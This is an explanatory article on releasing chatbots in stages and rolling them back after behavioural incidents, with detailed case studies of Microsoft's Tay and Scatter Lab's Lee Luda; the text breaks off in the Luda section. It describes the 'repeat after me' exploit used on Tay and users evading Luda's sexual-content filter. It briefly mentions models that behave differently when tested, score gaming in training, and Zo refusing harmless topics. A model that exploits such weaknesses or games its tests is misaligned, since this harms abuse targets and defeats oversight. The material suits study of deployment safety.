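# Staged Deployment and Rollback of Conversational AI After Behavioural Incidents

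## How a chatbot is released in stages and how it is taken back

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Companies offer chatbots as assistants, search tools, companions and accounts on social networks, and the most popular chatbots have hundreds of millions of users. Several times since 2016, a company has released a chatbot to the public, seen it behave in ways the company had not intended, and then limited it, gone back to an earlier version or shut it down.

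Staged deployment means releasing a system to successively larger groups, or with successively more features, and deciding at each step whether to continue. In a rollback, the company returns users to an earlier version of a model, prompt or program. Withdrawal is the broader term and covers anything from switching off one feature to closing the service. Software engineers developed most of these methods for websites, where a bad release causes crashes, delays or errors that a monitoring program can count. The methods only partly carry over to chatbots, because a chatbot can answer every message promptly and without technical errors while still insulting its users.

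### The parts of a deployed chatbot

The trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which the company computes from enormous amounts of text. The weights stay fixed until someone trains a new version. When a user sends a message, a surrounding program collects the earlier turns of the session (a turn is one user message with its reply, and a session is an unbroken series of turns). The program places the system prompt, which is the operator's standing instructions in plain language, before these turns. It may also add retrieved text, such as web pages from a search or notes the service has kept about the user. The model produces a reply from all of this text, and a separate output filter may block or replace the reply before the user sees it. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes an elaborate filter in which classifiers, programs that sort text into allowed and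 disallowed, check the output as the model generates it. Generation may pause while a larger model reviews the conversation. The user sends messages and reads replies through an interface, such as a website, a phone app or a public account on a social network.

An operator can change some of these parts in minutes, but others take weeks. The times below are order-of-magnitude estimates for a large hosted service.

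| Part | Time to change it | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Days to months, for training and testing | Send users to a saved older version, in about a day |
| System prompt | Minutes to hours | Restore the old wording, equally fast |
| Retrieved text | Minutes to cut off a source | Delete stored notes; pages on other people's websites stay as they are |
| Output filter | Minutes for a list of blocked words, longer for a trained classifier | Restore the old list or classifier |
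| Surrounding program | Hours to days | Reinstall the old build, once engineers know which change is at fault |
| Interface | Minutes on a website, longer in an installed app | The same, and app users must update again |

OpenAI's handling of a faulty ChatGPT update in April 2025 gives real times for the first two rows. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night and began returning users to the older model on Monday. The rollback took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. The prompt edit was a mitigation, meaning a quick change that reduces the harm while the cause remains.

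Noticing that a change needs reversing often takes longer than reversing it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traced a month of complaints about its programming assistant Claude Code to three changes made in March and April 2026, none of them to the model's weights (*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*). On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. It first tried making the setting more visible to users, then restored the old default on 7 April. On 26 March it changed the program around the model to discard old reasoning once when a user resumed a session after an hour's pause, but a bug made the program discard it at every later turn as well. Engineers took over a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April. On 16 April Anthropic added a limit on reply length to the system prompt, then removed it four days later after a broader set of tests showed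 a 3% drop on one of them. The summer before, users had also complained about the model when it had not changed, and InfoQ (2025) reported that three bugs in the infrastructure around the models had made Claude's answers worse.

A company can quickly repair some parts of a chatbot, such as its prompt, but a faulty change to those parts can also spread everywhere at once. During a Google Cloud outage in June 2025, faulty policy data reached every region within seconds, according to the incident report that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) excerpted on his blog. A company has as much reason to release an edited prompt in stages as it does a new model. After its problems with Claude Code, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts for any change that might lower the quality of the answers.

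A rollback also requires an earlier version to return to. In November 2026, OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 while its successor, GPT-6.2, was still reaching users (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*). Retiring a model does not by itself delete its weights, but a company that wants to roll back quickly has to keep the old version in working order, with servers to run it.

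### What a company can stage

The most obvious way to stage a release is by number of users. A company can also choose who gets access first, such as employees, invited testers, subscribers or a random sample. Country matters because languages, laws and sensitivities differ, and because a company can open or close a service country by country. *Canary Release* (2014), an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, listed random samples, employees and regions as ways to choose the first users.

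Companies can release features one at a time. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone in July 2026, it put its new agent for office work in the Mac and Windows apps first and planned to add it to the web later, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Two weeks earlier, it had previewed the models to around 20 companies whose participation the US government had approved, as Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported. The concern during the preview was misuse in hacking more than the models' conduct in conversation, but the method is the same.

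Operators can also stage a chatbot's release by whether replies are private or public and by session length, two dimensions that hardly exist for ordinary websites. A private reply reaches one person, while a public one reaches anybody who follows the account and shows others which provocations work. An operator can limit sessions to five turns, then twenty, then remove the limit, which delays the long conversations that short tests never reach.

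Sending a new version a share of traffic differs from giving it to a share of users. If a router sends a random 1% of messages to the new version, one conversation may pass through both versions, and the old model then continues from a reply that the new one wrote. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from its guidance for engineers who keep services running, warns of this kind of contamination in software generally. For a chatbot, the remedy is to assign each user, or at least each session, to one version.

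Even a small release stage can reach many people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, so a 1% stage would have reached five million of them.

### Tests before release and during it

An offline evaluation runs the new version on a fixed set of prompts, without live users, and scores the replies. It takes few resources and is repeatable. In red teaming, people or other models deliberately try to provoke failures. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time on automated attacks and had outside experts attack the system by hand. Red teaming can show that a failure is possible but gives little idea of how often ordinary users will run into it.

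*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, identifies three faults in the usual test sets for offline evaluation: they cover too few uses, their prompts are untypically hard or hostile, and models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. To address these faults, the paper proposes deployment simulation, which starts from real conversations with an earlier model. The researchers remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user message, let the new model write the next reply, and have automated graders count the misbehaviour. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 84% of cases where the real rate of some misbehaviour later rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. On the categories that OpenAI's set of difficult prompts also covered, the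 simulation was right in 92% of cases and the difficult prompts in 54%. The simulation's worst miss was for one way of gaming the training score, where it forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2. The method also produces only one reply per conversation, so it cannot show how a user and a new model would affect each other over many turns.

Chatbots can also be tested with simulated customers instead of real ones. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that each batch of 100 simulated conversations with a large customer-service chatbot took under ten minutes. These tests exposed several technical faults before any customer encountered them, but did not test how the real databases would behave.

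The main ways to test a new version on live users are the A/B test and the canary release. In an A/B test, the company randomly gives each user one of two versions and measures their reactions, such as thumbs up or thumbs down. In a canary release, it sends a small share of live traffic to the new version and compares the results with the rest of the traffic before expanding the release. Google treats canarying as effectively a form of A/B testing, but *Canary Release* advises keeping the two separate, because a canary release is used to detect problems within minutes or hours, while an A/B test may need days to show which version does better. Keeping them separate seems safer for chatbots, because users can like a faulty reply, and an A/B test that measures only approval would count that reply as a success.

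In Google's worked example, 5% of traffic goes to a new version that fails on 20% of requests. The overall error rate is then 1%, which an operator could easily mistake for ordinary noise. The operator can see the fault clearly only by measuring the new version (the canary) separately from the old one (the control). Comparing the whole service before and after a change is riskier, because people use a service differently on a Monday than on a Sunday.

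A stop rule sets in advance which result will halt the release. Kayenta, a tool from Google and Netflix, automates this. It scores the canary and, depending on preset limits, promotes it, fails it or sends it for human review, according to Google Cloud's *Introducing Kayenta*. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation company Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of the incidents in its own software, which leaves the rest to other safeguards.

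In an invented example, a company has ten million users, and its graders flag one reply in 10,000 from the current version as insulting. The company will halt the release if the new version's rate is more than double the control's, either overall or in sessions of more than thirty turns, provided there are at least ten flagged replies to judge by. At 1% of users, the new version writes a million replies and graders flag 110, so the release continues. At 10%, it writes ten million and graders flag 1,100, which is the same overall rate. But 40 of the 1,100 come from long sessions, where the control's rate would have produced two, so the company returns the million users to the old version, repairs the fault and starts again at 1%. This time the new version passes both stages and goes to 100%, and the company keeps the old one ready for a month. The first 1% stage had probably produced about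 four flagged replies in long sessions, too few to trigger the rule. The comparison of the cases covers how large a trial has to be.

### GPT-2 and the release of weights

In the best-known early staged release in AI, OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-2, a model that continues any text it receives, and published it in four sizes over nine months in 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists the sizes as 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. The company feared that people would use the larger models for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. Between releases, it watched online forums for misuse and let four outside institutions study the models, including Cornell University, which examined how easily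 machine-written text deceives people. OpenAI had found little evidence of misuse by the time it published the largest model.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in increasingly powerful versions, without limiting the number of users at any stage. It could not roll back a release because anyone could download the weights and keep them, so each stage could inform only the decision about the next. Even then, OpenAI had only partial control, since outsiders were building similar models. One student who had replicated GPT-2 chose not to publish the model, but another group published its own.

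A company that runs a chatbot as a service keeps the weights on its own machines, so it can watch how people use the model and cut off access. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* stresses this advantage. A developer that publishes the weights loses both abilities. In the model card for gpt-oss, a pair of models with downloadable weights, OpenAI warned that it could not add safeguards or revoke access after release. A plan to start with a service and publish the weights later can also fail. Someone leaked the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion 12 days after its hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

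*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large general-purpose models, points out that outside testers with early access may seem to risk losing that access by sharing unflattering outputs. It proposes that a neutral board choose the testers. Without such a board, few reported problems may mean that the system is sound or that testers were cautious about reporting them.

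### Behavioural incidents and the evidence for them

A behavioural incident here means an episode in which a released chatbot says or does things its maker did not intend and would not accept. This excludes outages and data thefts. For example, Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5* (2026) reports that users of two Claude models met errors for about four hours on 14 January 2026, until Anthropic rolled back a faulty deployment. This was not a behavioural incident, because the models had said nothing objectionable.

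The seven cases are Microsoft's Tay (2016), the South Korean companion bot Lee Luda (2020 to 2022), Meta's demonstrations BlenderBot 3 and Galactica (2022, taken as a pair), Microsoft's Bing Chat (2022 and 2023), OpenAI's GPT-4o update (2025), ChatGPT's talk of goblins (2025 and 2026) and xAI's Grok (2025 and 2026). In each case, people outside the company could use the system, its replies drew public attention, the maker then changed or withdrew something, and enough documents survive to put the steps in order. The sources of the trouble also differed, and included hostile users, private training data, long sessions and edited instructions.

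A fault that a canary release catches at 1% of traffic seldom becomes news, so seven cases chosen from public failures cannot show how often staging works.

Most of the evidence comes from the companies and the press. Companies know the most, but they decide what to publish and usually write once they have a remedy to announce. Willison called OpenAI's first account of the GPT-4o episode "relatively thin" and welcomed the fuller one that followed. In a passage Willison quoted, Anthropic said it does not typically share as much technical detail as it did when explaining its 2025 bugs. Parties to the same release may also describe it differently. OpenAI wrote that it had limited the GPT-5.6 preview at the government's request, but a White House official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies."

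Press reports lean the other way, towards the most startling replies. A screenshot proves little about what the user typed beforehand, and it almost never comes with a count of that day's ordinary conversations. For most of the seven cases, the record is therefore far better evidence of the sequence of events and a probable cause than of how often such replies occurred.

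## Tay, 2016: a bot that posted in public and repeated what users told it

Microsoft released Tay on the morning of Wednesday 23 March 2016 and took it offline about 16 hours later. Tay was a chatbot that talked like an American teenager. It chatted with people on Twitter, where its replies were public, and on the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. Microsoft's research division and its Bing search team built it for 18- to 24-year-olds. The company's website said Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it (quoted in Snopes, 2016).

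### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed much of the day on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). At 11:00 a discussion of Tay began on the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum whose members like to provoke people. For almost six hours they baited the bot more or less at random and, by Thomas's account, without corrupting it. At about 16:50 a Twitter user discovered by accident that Tay would post whatever followed the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later someone posted instructions and an example on 4chan.

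By the evening Tay had posted praise of Hitler, racial slurs and a call for genocide. Some posts attacked people outside the conversation. The game developer Zoë Quinn, a frequent target of online harassment, published a screenshot of an insult that Tay had posted at another user's prompting, as The Washington Post reported in *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016). Just after midnight the account posted a goodnight message and then stopped posting. Thomas gives no time zone, but if his times match those in the press, this was about seven hours after the instructions appeared.

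On Thursday morning Microsoft began deleting the worst posts. It also blocked users who had prompted them, according to Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk*. Several posts were still up at 10 a.m. Pacific time, according to BuzzFeed News's *Racist Twitter Bot Went Awry Due To “Coordinated Effort” By Users*. Microsoft first attributed the inappropriate replies to how some people were talking to a program that was still learning. Later that day it blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". On Friday 25 March Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, apologised in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016) and wrote that Tay would return only when the company was confident it could better anticipate malicious intent.

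The Verge, in *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), reported that Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets. Over 16 hours, that is an average of about 6,000 an hour, or 100 a minute. A reviewer who spends six seconds on each post gets through ten a minute, so approving every post in advance would have taken ten people reading without a break, and more at busy times. Microsoft could have afforded that, though replies would have slowed. Noticing a problem would have taken fewer people, since one person could have kept up by reading every tenth post. At the average rate, Tay would have posted about 42,000 times in the seven hours after the instructions appeared. In *TayAndYou*, the machine-learning researcher Stephen Merity, writing as Smerity, concluded that so many posts left little or no room for quality control, and that users were almost certain to find any insulting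 reply the system could produce.

### What Microsoft had prepared

Lee wrote that Microsoft had built in a lot of filtering, run user studies with varied groups and stress-tested the bot "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience". The wording suggests that testers mainly checked whether well-meaning people enjoyed the conversation, although Lee also wrote that the company had prepared for many types of abuse. Microsoft had also run a closed beta for invited users. BuzzFeed News reported that Tay, when asked during the beta whether it would kill baby Hitler, answered "of course".

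Reporters disagreed about how Tay was filtered. Business Insider, in *Microsoft deletes racist, genocidal tweets from AI chatbot Tay* (2016), thought it was clear that the developers had put no limits on Tay's vocabulary. But New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* reported that Tay had prepared answers on some sensitive subjects, such as Eric Garner, who died in 2014 after police put him in a chokehold. Tay also gave nearly identical disapproving replies about Gamergate, an online campaign that harassed women in the games industry. The Washington Post took these replies as a sign that staff had stepped in during the day, whereas Thomas thought they came from a rule written to frustrate trolls.

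*How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*, from BuzzFeed News, describes an exchange that explains the conflicting reports. When a user tried to get Tay to make an antisemitic remark, it declined to comment on the subject. The user then typed "repeat after me", and Tay posted the remark. The safeguard apparently responded to certain subjects in a user's message but did not check the text Tay was about to post. An output filter with even a short list of slurs would have stopped many of the dictated posts. When BuzzFeed News asked why Microsoft had not blocked such words, a spokesperson had no immediate explanation.

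Lee attributed the episode to a coordinated attack on "a vulnerability", which he did not name. The 4chan instructions support his claim that the attack was coordinated, but it required no skill beyond typing three words, and a user had found it by accident. Users also exploited Tay's ability to circle a face in a photograph and add a caption, by sending it pictures of Hitler.

### Repetition, learning or old tweets

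Davi Ottenheimer argued in *Repeat After Me* (2016), on his blog flyingpenguin, that Tay had learned nothing from its abusers. A user typed "repeat after me", Tay agreed, the user typed something offensive and Tay posted it. The user could then share a screenshot of only Tay's post, so that the remark looked like the bot's own. Ottenheimer wrote that he had analysed tens of thousands of tweets and that almost all the objectionable ones had been dictated in this way. He published no count, only a small, non-random sample.

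Thomas agreed and attributed the command to poor quality control. He thought it was too blunt for a program designed to chat, and guessed that engineers had used it early in development to feed the bot text and that nobody had removed it before launch. He had first believed that Tay stored and reused the dictated phrases, but he withdrew this claim the same day after finding no instance of it. He said he had no access to Tay's code or Microsoft's test results.

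In a follow-up post, *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas proposed a source for the rule. Hobbyists had long built chatbots from free collections of hand-written rules, the best known being those of a bot called ALICE. Each rule pairs a pattern with a reply, so a rule can make a bot repeat whatever words follow "repeat this". Thomas found such a rule in ALICE and inferred that Microsoft had used the same collection or a similar one. His evidence is weaker than his title suggests, because Tay obeyed the phrase "repeat after me" and ALICE did not. In the rule file he found, the reply to that phrase was a refusal to play word games, and the version he tried online answered with three dots. The general argument about quality control doesn't depend on ALICE, because somebody at Microsoft could have written the rule from scratch.

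Most news reports gave a different explanation, that users had taught Tay to hate. BuzzFeed News wrote that the program absorbed hate speech as part of its learning and began to produce it unprompted. Microsoft had encouraged this reading. Before the launch, its researcher Kati London had told BuzzFeed News that Tay got smarter the more people talked to it, and the company's first statement on Thursday also referred to learning. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) still held that Tay had taken in some of the trolls' language and repeated it without a command. Academic work adopted the same premise, including *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016), a study of how users perceived Tay's personality.

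The evidence that Tay learned from users comes from replies that nobody had dictated. Tay answered a question about the Holocaust with "It was made up", as quoted in The Forward's *Microsoft’s A.I. Twitter Robot Praises Hitler, Endorses Trump, Denies Holocaust*. When another user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Tay also sent a reply about rape to an MIT Technology Review reporter who had done little more than tease it about its taste in music. Repetition on command cannot account for any of these replies. Ottenheimer dismissed the Gervais reply as one of a couple of illogical sequences that The Guardian had managed to find, but that argument addresses how rare such replies were and doesn't explain their cause.

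Tay's undictated replies do not show that it learned from its users that day, either. Smerity suggested that they came from the material Microsoft had used to train the bot before launch. He found that one apparently witty reply duplicated a tweet from a month earlier, and he expected most of the replies that drew attention, whether clever or offensive, to be near copies of old tweets. If so, Tay may never have updated itself from live conversations. An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog, who claimed to have worked on an early version of Tay, called it a search engine. Nobody has confirmed the claim, but the description would fit a program that looked up old replies.

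The Holocaust answer is consistent with either explanation. "It was made up" is a common phrase that suits any question about whether something really happened, and a program that matches replies to questions without understanding them could have taken it from ordinary tweets about anything. It could equally have learned the phrase that afternoon from a user who denied the Holocaust. Thomas thought the Gervais sentence was typical of a program that generates text from a large body of writing and joins related words wrongly.

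Tay's contradictions are some evidence against the idea that it learned its opinions from users. The Verge noted that within 15 hours Tay had called feminism a cult and a cancer but had also said it loved feminism. Tay also both praised and demeaned Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, without being told to repeat anything in either case. If Tay had steadily absorbed its abusers' opinions, it should have drifted in one direction, whereas drawing on a mixed stock of old tweets would have made it contradict itself from the start. This evidence is suggestive at best, because Tay's users also disagreed with one another.

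Dictation therefore explains many, and probably most, of the worst posts. Bad training data explains the rest at least as well as live learning does. The right repair depended on the cause. If the cause was a leftover rule, Microsoft could have deleted it within hours. If the bot had absorbed abuse from users, Microsoft could have restored a copy saved before launch and switched off learning. If the fault was in the training data, the saved copy would have had the same defect, and only cleaning the data and training again would have helped. Posts that a bot retrieves can also influence its replies without any training, as posts on X later did with Grok.

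Microsoft could answer most of the open questions about Tay from its records, but it has published neither the bot's logs nor its design. Outsiders do not know whether the repeat command was a deliberate game or a leftover feature, or whether the program changed at all during the day. They know the training material only as cleaned and filtered "public data", plus some lines by professional comedians. Nobody has published how many of the 96,000 tweets were offensive, or how many of the offensive ones users had dictated.

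### The case against Microsoft and the case for it

The most thorough published criticism is *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, by the computer scientists Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017). They define learning software as software that changes its own program in response to its interactions, and they argue that all such software has the kind of weakness Tay had. They say developers cannot know in advance how it will behave, so developers should expect surprises and prepare for them before release. They do not accept ignorance of what a program might become as an excuse, and they had warned about this in 2008.

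They set four duties for developers. The software should first learn in a controlled setting with volunteers. A body like the boards that review university experiments on human subjects should oversee the work, backed by better law. Developers should be open about what they do not know about the system. Learning software also needs more testing, more filtering and longer lead times than other programs.

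Miller and colleagues also answer the defence that Microsoft shut Tay down quickly. They regard the shutdown as reactive and question whether Microsoft was responding to the tweets or to the public outcry over them. They argue that professional standards required at least human monitoring for the first 24 hours, and that this would have kept every offensive post from the public. That is true only if staff approve each post before it appears, the arrangement that needed ten readers at a time.

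Their argument assumes that Tay was software that learned, but it might not have been. If Thomas or Merity is right, the fault was in a fixed rule or a fixed body of text, and ordinary testing could have found it. That would make Microsoft look worse, because the failure would not have been hard to predict. The advice to monitor closely and to start with volunteers is sound whatever the cause.

In Microsoft's favour, it had tested Tay and tried it on invited users, and it stopped the bot within a day. Lee blamed an attack but took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time". He also had a serious argument for releasing early, that developers cannot foresee every misuse and have to improve a system with many people, often in public. A ZDNet article, which SoS-VO summarised in *The Lesson of Microsoft's Tay*, likewise defended such experiments, provided the company first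 works out the worst that could happen, has testers look for something worse, and reduces the danger. But Microsoft could have reached many people through private conversations, so Lee's argument does not explain why Tay's first large audience had to be all of Twitter.

### XiaoIce and the evidence from China

Microsoft's main reason for confidence was XiaoIce, a similar chatbot it had released in China in 2014. Lee wrote that about 40 million people used it. On the day Tay launched, Fortune (2016) had reported 15 million users on the social network Weibo. BuzzFeed News noted that Microsoft's bots in China and Japan had never faced anything like the attack on Tay.

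XiaoIce's record in China was good evidence that people would enjoy such a bot, but much weaker evidence about safety. Lee wrote that Microsoft wanted to know whether one would be "just as captivating" in a very different culture. Young people in China turned to XiaoIce when they had lost a job or had a broken heart, and often told it that they loved it, according to a New York Times report quoted by Santa Clara University. Microsoft could learn from millions of such conversations how often the bot offended people who wanted company, but very little about what would happen when a few hundred people tried to make it offensive. On Twitter, once one user found a way to do this, the rest could be using it five minutes later. The Chinese conversations also could not test Tay's English training text or English filters. China's strict control of online speech probably also discouraged users from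 provoking the bot into political outbursts.

XiaoIce did run into political trouble the following year. In March 2017 the Chinese technology company Tencent introduced two chatbots on its messaging service QQ, as ABC Australia reported in *Rogue chatbots taken offline in China* (2017). One was XiaoIce under its Chinese name, XiaoBing, and the other was BabyQ, which Tencent had developed with the Beijing company Turing Robot. Users then circulated screenshots of unpatriotic answers. XiaoBing said its "China dream" was to go to America. BabyQ answered "no" when asked whether it loved the Communist Party. When a user wished the party long life, BabyQ asked whether such a corrupt and useless system could live long, according to SBS's *Chinese chatbots pulled after going rogue*.

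Tencent removed both bots at the start of August, though accounts of the timing differ. Business Day (2017) reported that on Wednesday 2 August BabyQ was gone but XiaoBing was still answering on QQ. A day later, *Naughty chatbots and China's smoke-filled room* (Goldkorn, 2017) cited the Chinese news site Sina as reporting that both were suspended for an unknown period, and *Uh Oh* (Darrow, 2017) relayed the same from the Financial Times. Tencent probably withdrew BabyQ first and XiaoBing soon afterwards. The South China Morning Post attributed the removals to censorship. Nobody has shown that an official asked for them, and China's internet regulator did not respond to questions.

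The answers that got the two bots removed from QQ insulted no user and would have gone unnoticed in most countries. The decision also belonged to Tencent, which ran QQ, so Microsoft could lose its place there without choosing to withdraw its bot. XiaoBing remained available on WeChat, Tencent's other messaging app, where it answered political questions by saying it was too young to understand, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures. By that Friday, BabyQ was suggesting a change of topic when asked about the party on its developer's own website.

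### The accidental return and the successor

Tay came back once, by mistake, five days after Lee's apology. The Week's *Microsoft's racist chatbot briefly returned to Twitter. It did not go well* reports that the account began posting again at around 3 a.m. Eastern time on 30 March. One tweet was about smoking drugs in front of the police. Tay then sent "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, filling the feeds of more than 200,000 followers (Fortune, 2016). MacSurfer's *Microsoft's Tay AI chatbot wakes up, starts tweeting like crazy* puts the length of the burst at about 15 minutes, and HotHardware's *Microsoft's Tay Chatbot Trades Hate Speech For Olympic-Level Spamming In Floptastic Return* puts the number of tweets at a few thousand. Microsoft took the bot down again, made the account private, and said staff had inadvertently activated Tay on Twitter during testing.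 No evidence has emerged of a hack, a possibility some reporters raised.

Business Insider, in *Microsoft's genocidal AI chatbot is broken again*, guessed that Tay automatically sent the message to anyone who wrote to it too often, as a safeguard against floods of messages. Once Tay had addressed the message to its own account, it would have received it as a new message, detected that the sender was writing too often and replied again, creating a flood of its own messages.

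Microsoft had stopped Tay but left the program connected to its public Twitter account, so a mistake during testing started it posting again. Revoking the program's Twitter password would have prevented this, and a separate test account would have let engineers work without posting to the public one. A limit on posts per minute, enforced outside the bot's own program, would have contained the loop even if both other measures had failed.

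In December 2016 Microsoft released a successor, Zo, far more cautiously. At first people could use it only by invitation and only on the messaging app Kik, according to an extract from Wired UK in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 6*. This limited both the number of users and the audience for any bad reply. Zo also ended conversations about politics and religion, and if a user persisted it left with a line such as "im better than u bye". It stayed in service until 2019. According to The Hustle's *Why, though?*, Quartz complained that Microsoft had overcorrected and that Zo refused to talk about the Middle East even with a user who had mentioned living there.

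## Lee Luda, 2020 to 2022: a South Korean companion bot built on private messages

On 23 December 2020 Scatter Lab, a startup in Seoul, released a chatbot called Lee Luda (spelled Iruda in some English-language reports) on Facebook Messenger. Luda was a companion bot for small talk, with the persona of a 20-year-old female student. More than 750,000 people used it in its first three weeks, according to Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021). Over 80% were teenagers, according to Lee Hyo-jin's *Controversial chatbot leaves lessons on AI use ethics*. Scatter Lab suspended the service on 11 January 2021, after complaints about hateful replies, sexual conversations and the private messages it had used to build the bot. Four days later it said it would destroy Luda's database and dialogue model. A rebuilt version, Luda 2.0, opened in October 2022.

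Luda answered each user privately, whereas Tay had posted on Twitter. Luda's worst replies still became public because users shared screenshots, many of them on a board about Luda at DC Inside, a South Korean forum similar to Reddit. Outsiders also know much more about how Luda worked than about how Tay did, because a regulator investigated Luda and announced its findings.

### How Luda chose its replies

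Scatter Lab already ran two apps, Text At and Science of Love, which analysed the feelings between two people from their messages. Users gave the apps their conversations from KakaoTalk, South Korea's most popular messaging service. As Jo explained in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*, the company trained a model for Luda on about 9.4 billion sentences from some 600,000 users' conversations. It also put about 100 million sentences by women in their twenties into a store of possible replies, and Luda answered by sending one of them.

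This made Luda a retrieval chatbot, a program that picks its replies from a stock of existing sentences. Such a program usually turns the recent conversation and every stored sentence into lists of numbers. During training, engineers adjust this conversion so that a message and a person's real reply to it score as a good match. When a user writes something new, the program scores the stored sentences against it and sends one of the best. A generative model, such as those behind ChatGPT, instead composes its reply piece by piece and may produce a sentence nobody has written before.

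Retrieval has two advantages for a companion bot. The replies sound natural because people wrote them, and the company has a list of everything the bot can say. Scatter Lab's staff could in principle have read the whole list before launch, but at two seconds a sentence this would have taken one person about 28 years of full-time work.

The design could produce prejudiced replies in two ways. Some stored sentences were probably prejudiced to begin with, since people write things to a partner that they would not say in public. Others were harmless in their original conversation but became hateful as answers to a different question. When a user asked about lesbians, Luda replied with words such as "disgusting" and "creepy", according to Buaeri's *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended*. Somebody may have first written those words about a lesbian, or about an insect or a horror film. In either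 case, the user took the reply as the bot's opinion, although it had none.

Luda could disclose personal details for the same reason, because a real person's sentence might contain a real name or address. Scatter Lab said it had removed names, email addresses, all numbers and all English text. It also admitted that its filter had missed some real names depending on the context, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Names are hard to filter in Korean because many are also ordinary words. The bot's own name, Iruda, is also a verb meaning "to achieve". Deleting the digits from a message also leaves in the names of any street, school or workplace the writer mentioned.

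Cho, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating How Users Game and Display Conversation with Human-Like Agents*, studied conversations that users had posted on DC Inside. They found that Luda sometimes responded to everyday topics, such as an address for ordering chicken, with unrelated private information. They suggested that the model might have reconstructed this information. Because Luda was a retrieval chatbot, a simpler explanation is that someone had once typed the sentence to a partner and it was still in its database.

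### What the beta test repaired

Scatter Lab had seen hateful replies before the launch. In its statement announcing the suspension, the company said it had filtered discriminatory terms and hateful expressions as soon as it discovered them during the beta test. It said it had already dealt with the cases known at that point and was adding newly discovered expressions and keywords to the filter.

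The beta test therefore did find the fault, but the company treated each example as a separate problem. Suppose one in 100,000 of the 100 million stored sentences is offensive whatever the question. That makes 1,000 offensive sentences, and if testers find and block 100, 900 remain for the public to find. In three weeks, 750,000 users tested the bot far more thoroughly than a startup could in any beta test.

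A longer list of blocked words would still have missed ordinary sentences that become hateful in answer to a particular question. Blocking "creepy" would stop Luda from chatting about horror films, but it could still answer a question about a minority with "I don't want to sit near them". Blocking any mention of lesbians would shut out users who want to talk about their own lives. An effective filter has to judge the user's message and the proposed reply together. Tay's safeguard apparently responded only to the subject of the user's message, while a list of forbidden expressions applied only to replies ignores what the user asked.

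Jeon Chang-bae, chairman of the Korea Artificial Intelligence Ethics Association, told Lee Hyo-jin that Scatter Lab should have run sufficient simulations and beta tests before opening Luda to the public. More testing would have lengthened the list of blocked expressions, but it would have prevented the incident only if the company had drawn a different conclusion from the results. According to Lee Hyo-jin, Scatter Lab first reacted to the complaints by pointing to its keyword filter and saying that Luda needed some time for additional training and would become stable, which suggests that it might have reacted to test results the same way.

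### Hateful replies, sexual conversations and private messages

All three complaints were circulating on 10 January, the day before the suspension. *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection?*, by Choi, reported that a growing number of people online were demanding an end to the service after learning where its training data came from. The complaints have different causes, and fixing one does little to resolve the others.

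Besides its remarks about lesbians, Luda drew complaints of hate speech for calling subway seats reserved for pregnant women "disgusting" and saying that Black people looked "creepy". Asked about being disabled, it replied that disabled people "inevitably have to die". Some users had tried to provoke such replies, but provocation does not explain all of them. Cho and colleagues collected 639 conversations that users had posted on the forum between 1 and 8 January, before most of the trolls arrived. They classed 61 of these, or just under 10%, as mainly about hate speech or controversial social issues. In some of the 61, Luda was the first to raise the controversial subject, with users who were not testing it and who told the forum they were astonished. These figures don't measure how often Luda offended people in general, because users choose the most striking conversations to post.

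The second complaint was about how users treated Luda. Some drew it into explicit conversations and shared online how they had trained it to respond. Cho and colleagues counted 89 conversations with sexual harassment or perversion, the same number as those in which the user treated Luda as a romantic partner. Some users got past the safety filter by using innocent words that still drew a sexual reply, so blocking words failed here as well. The training data probably made this easier, since much of it was chats between couples.

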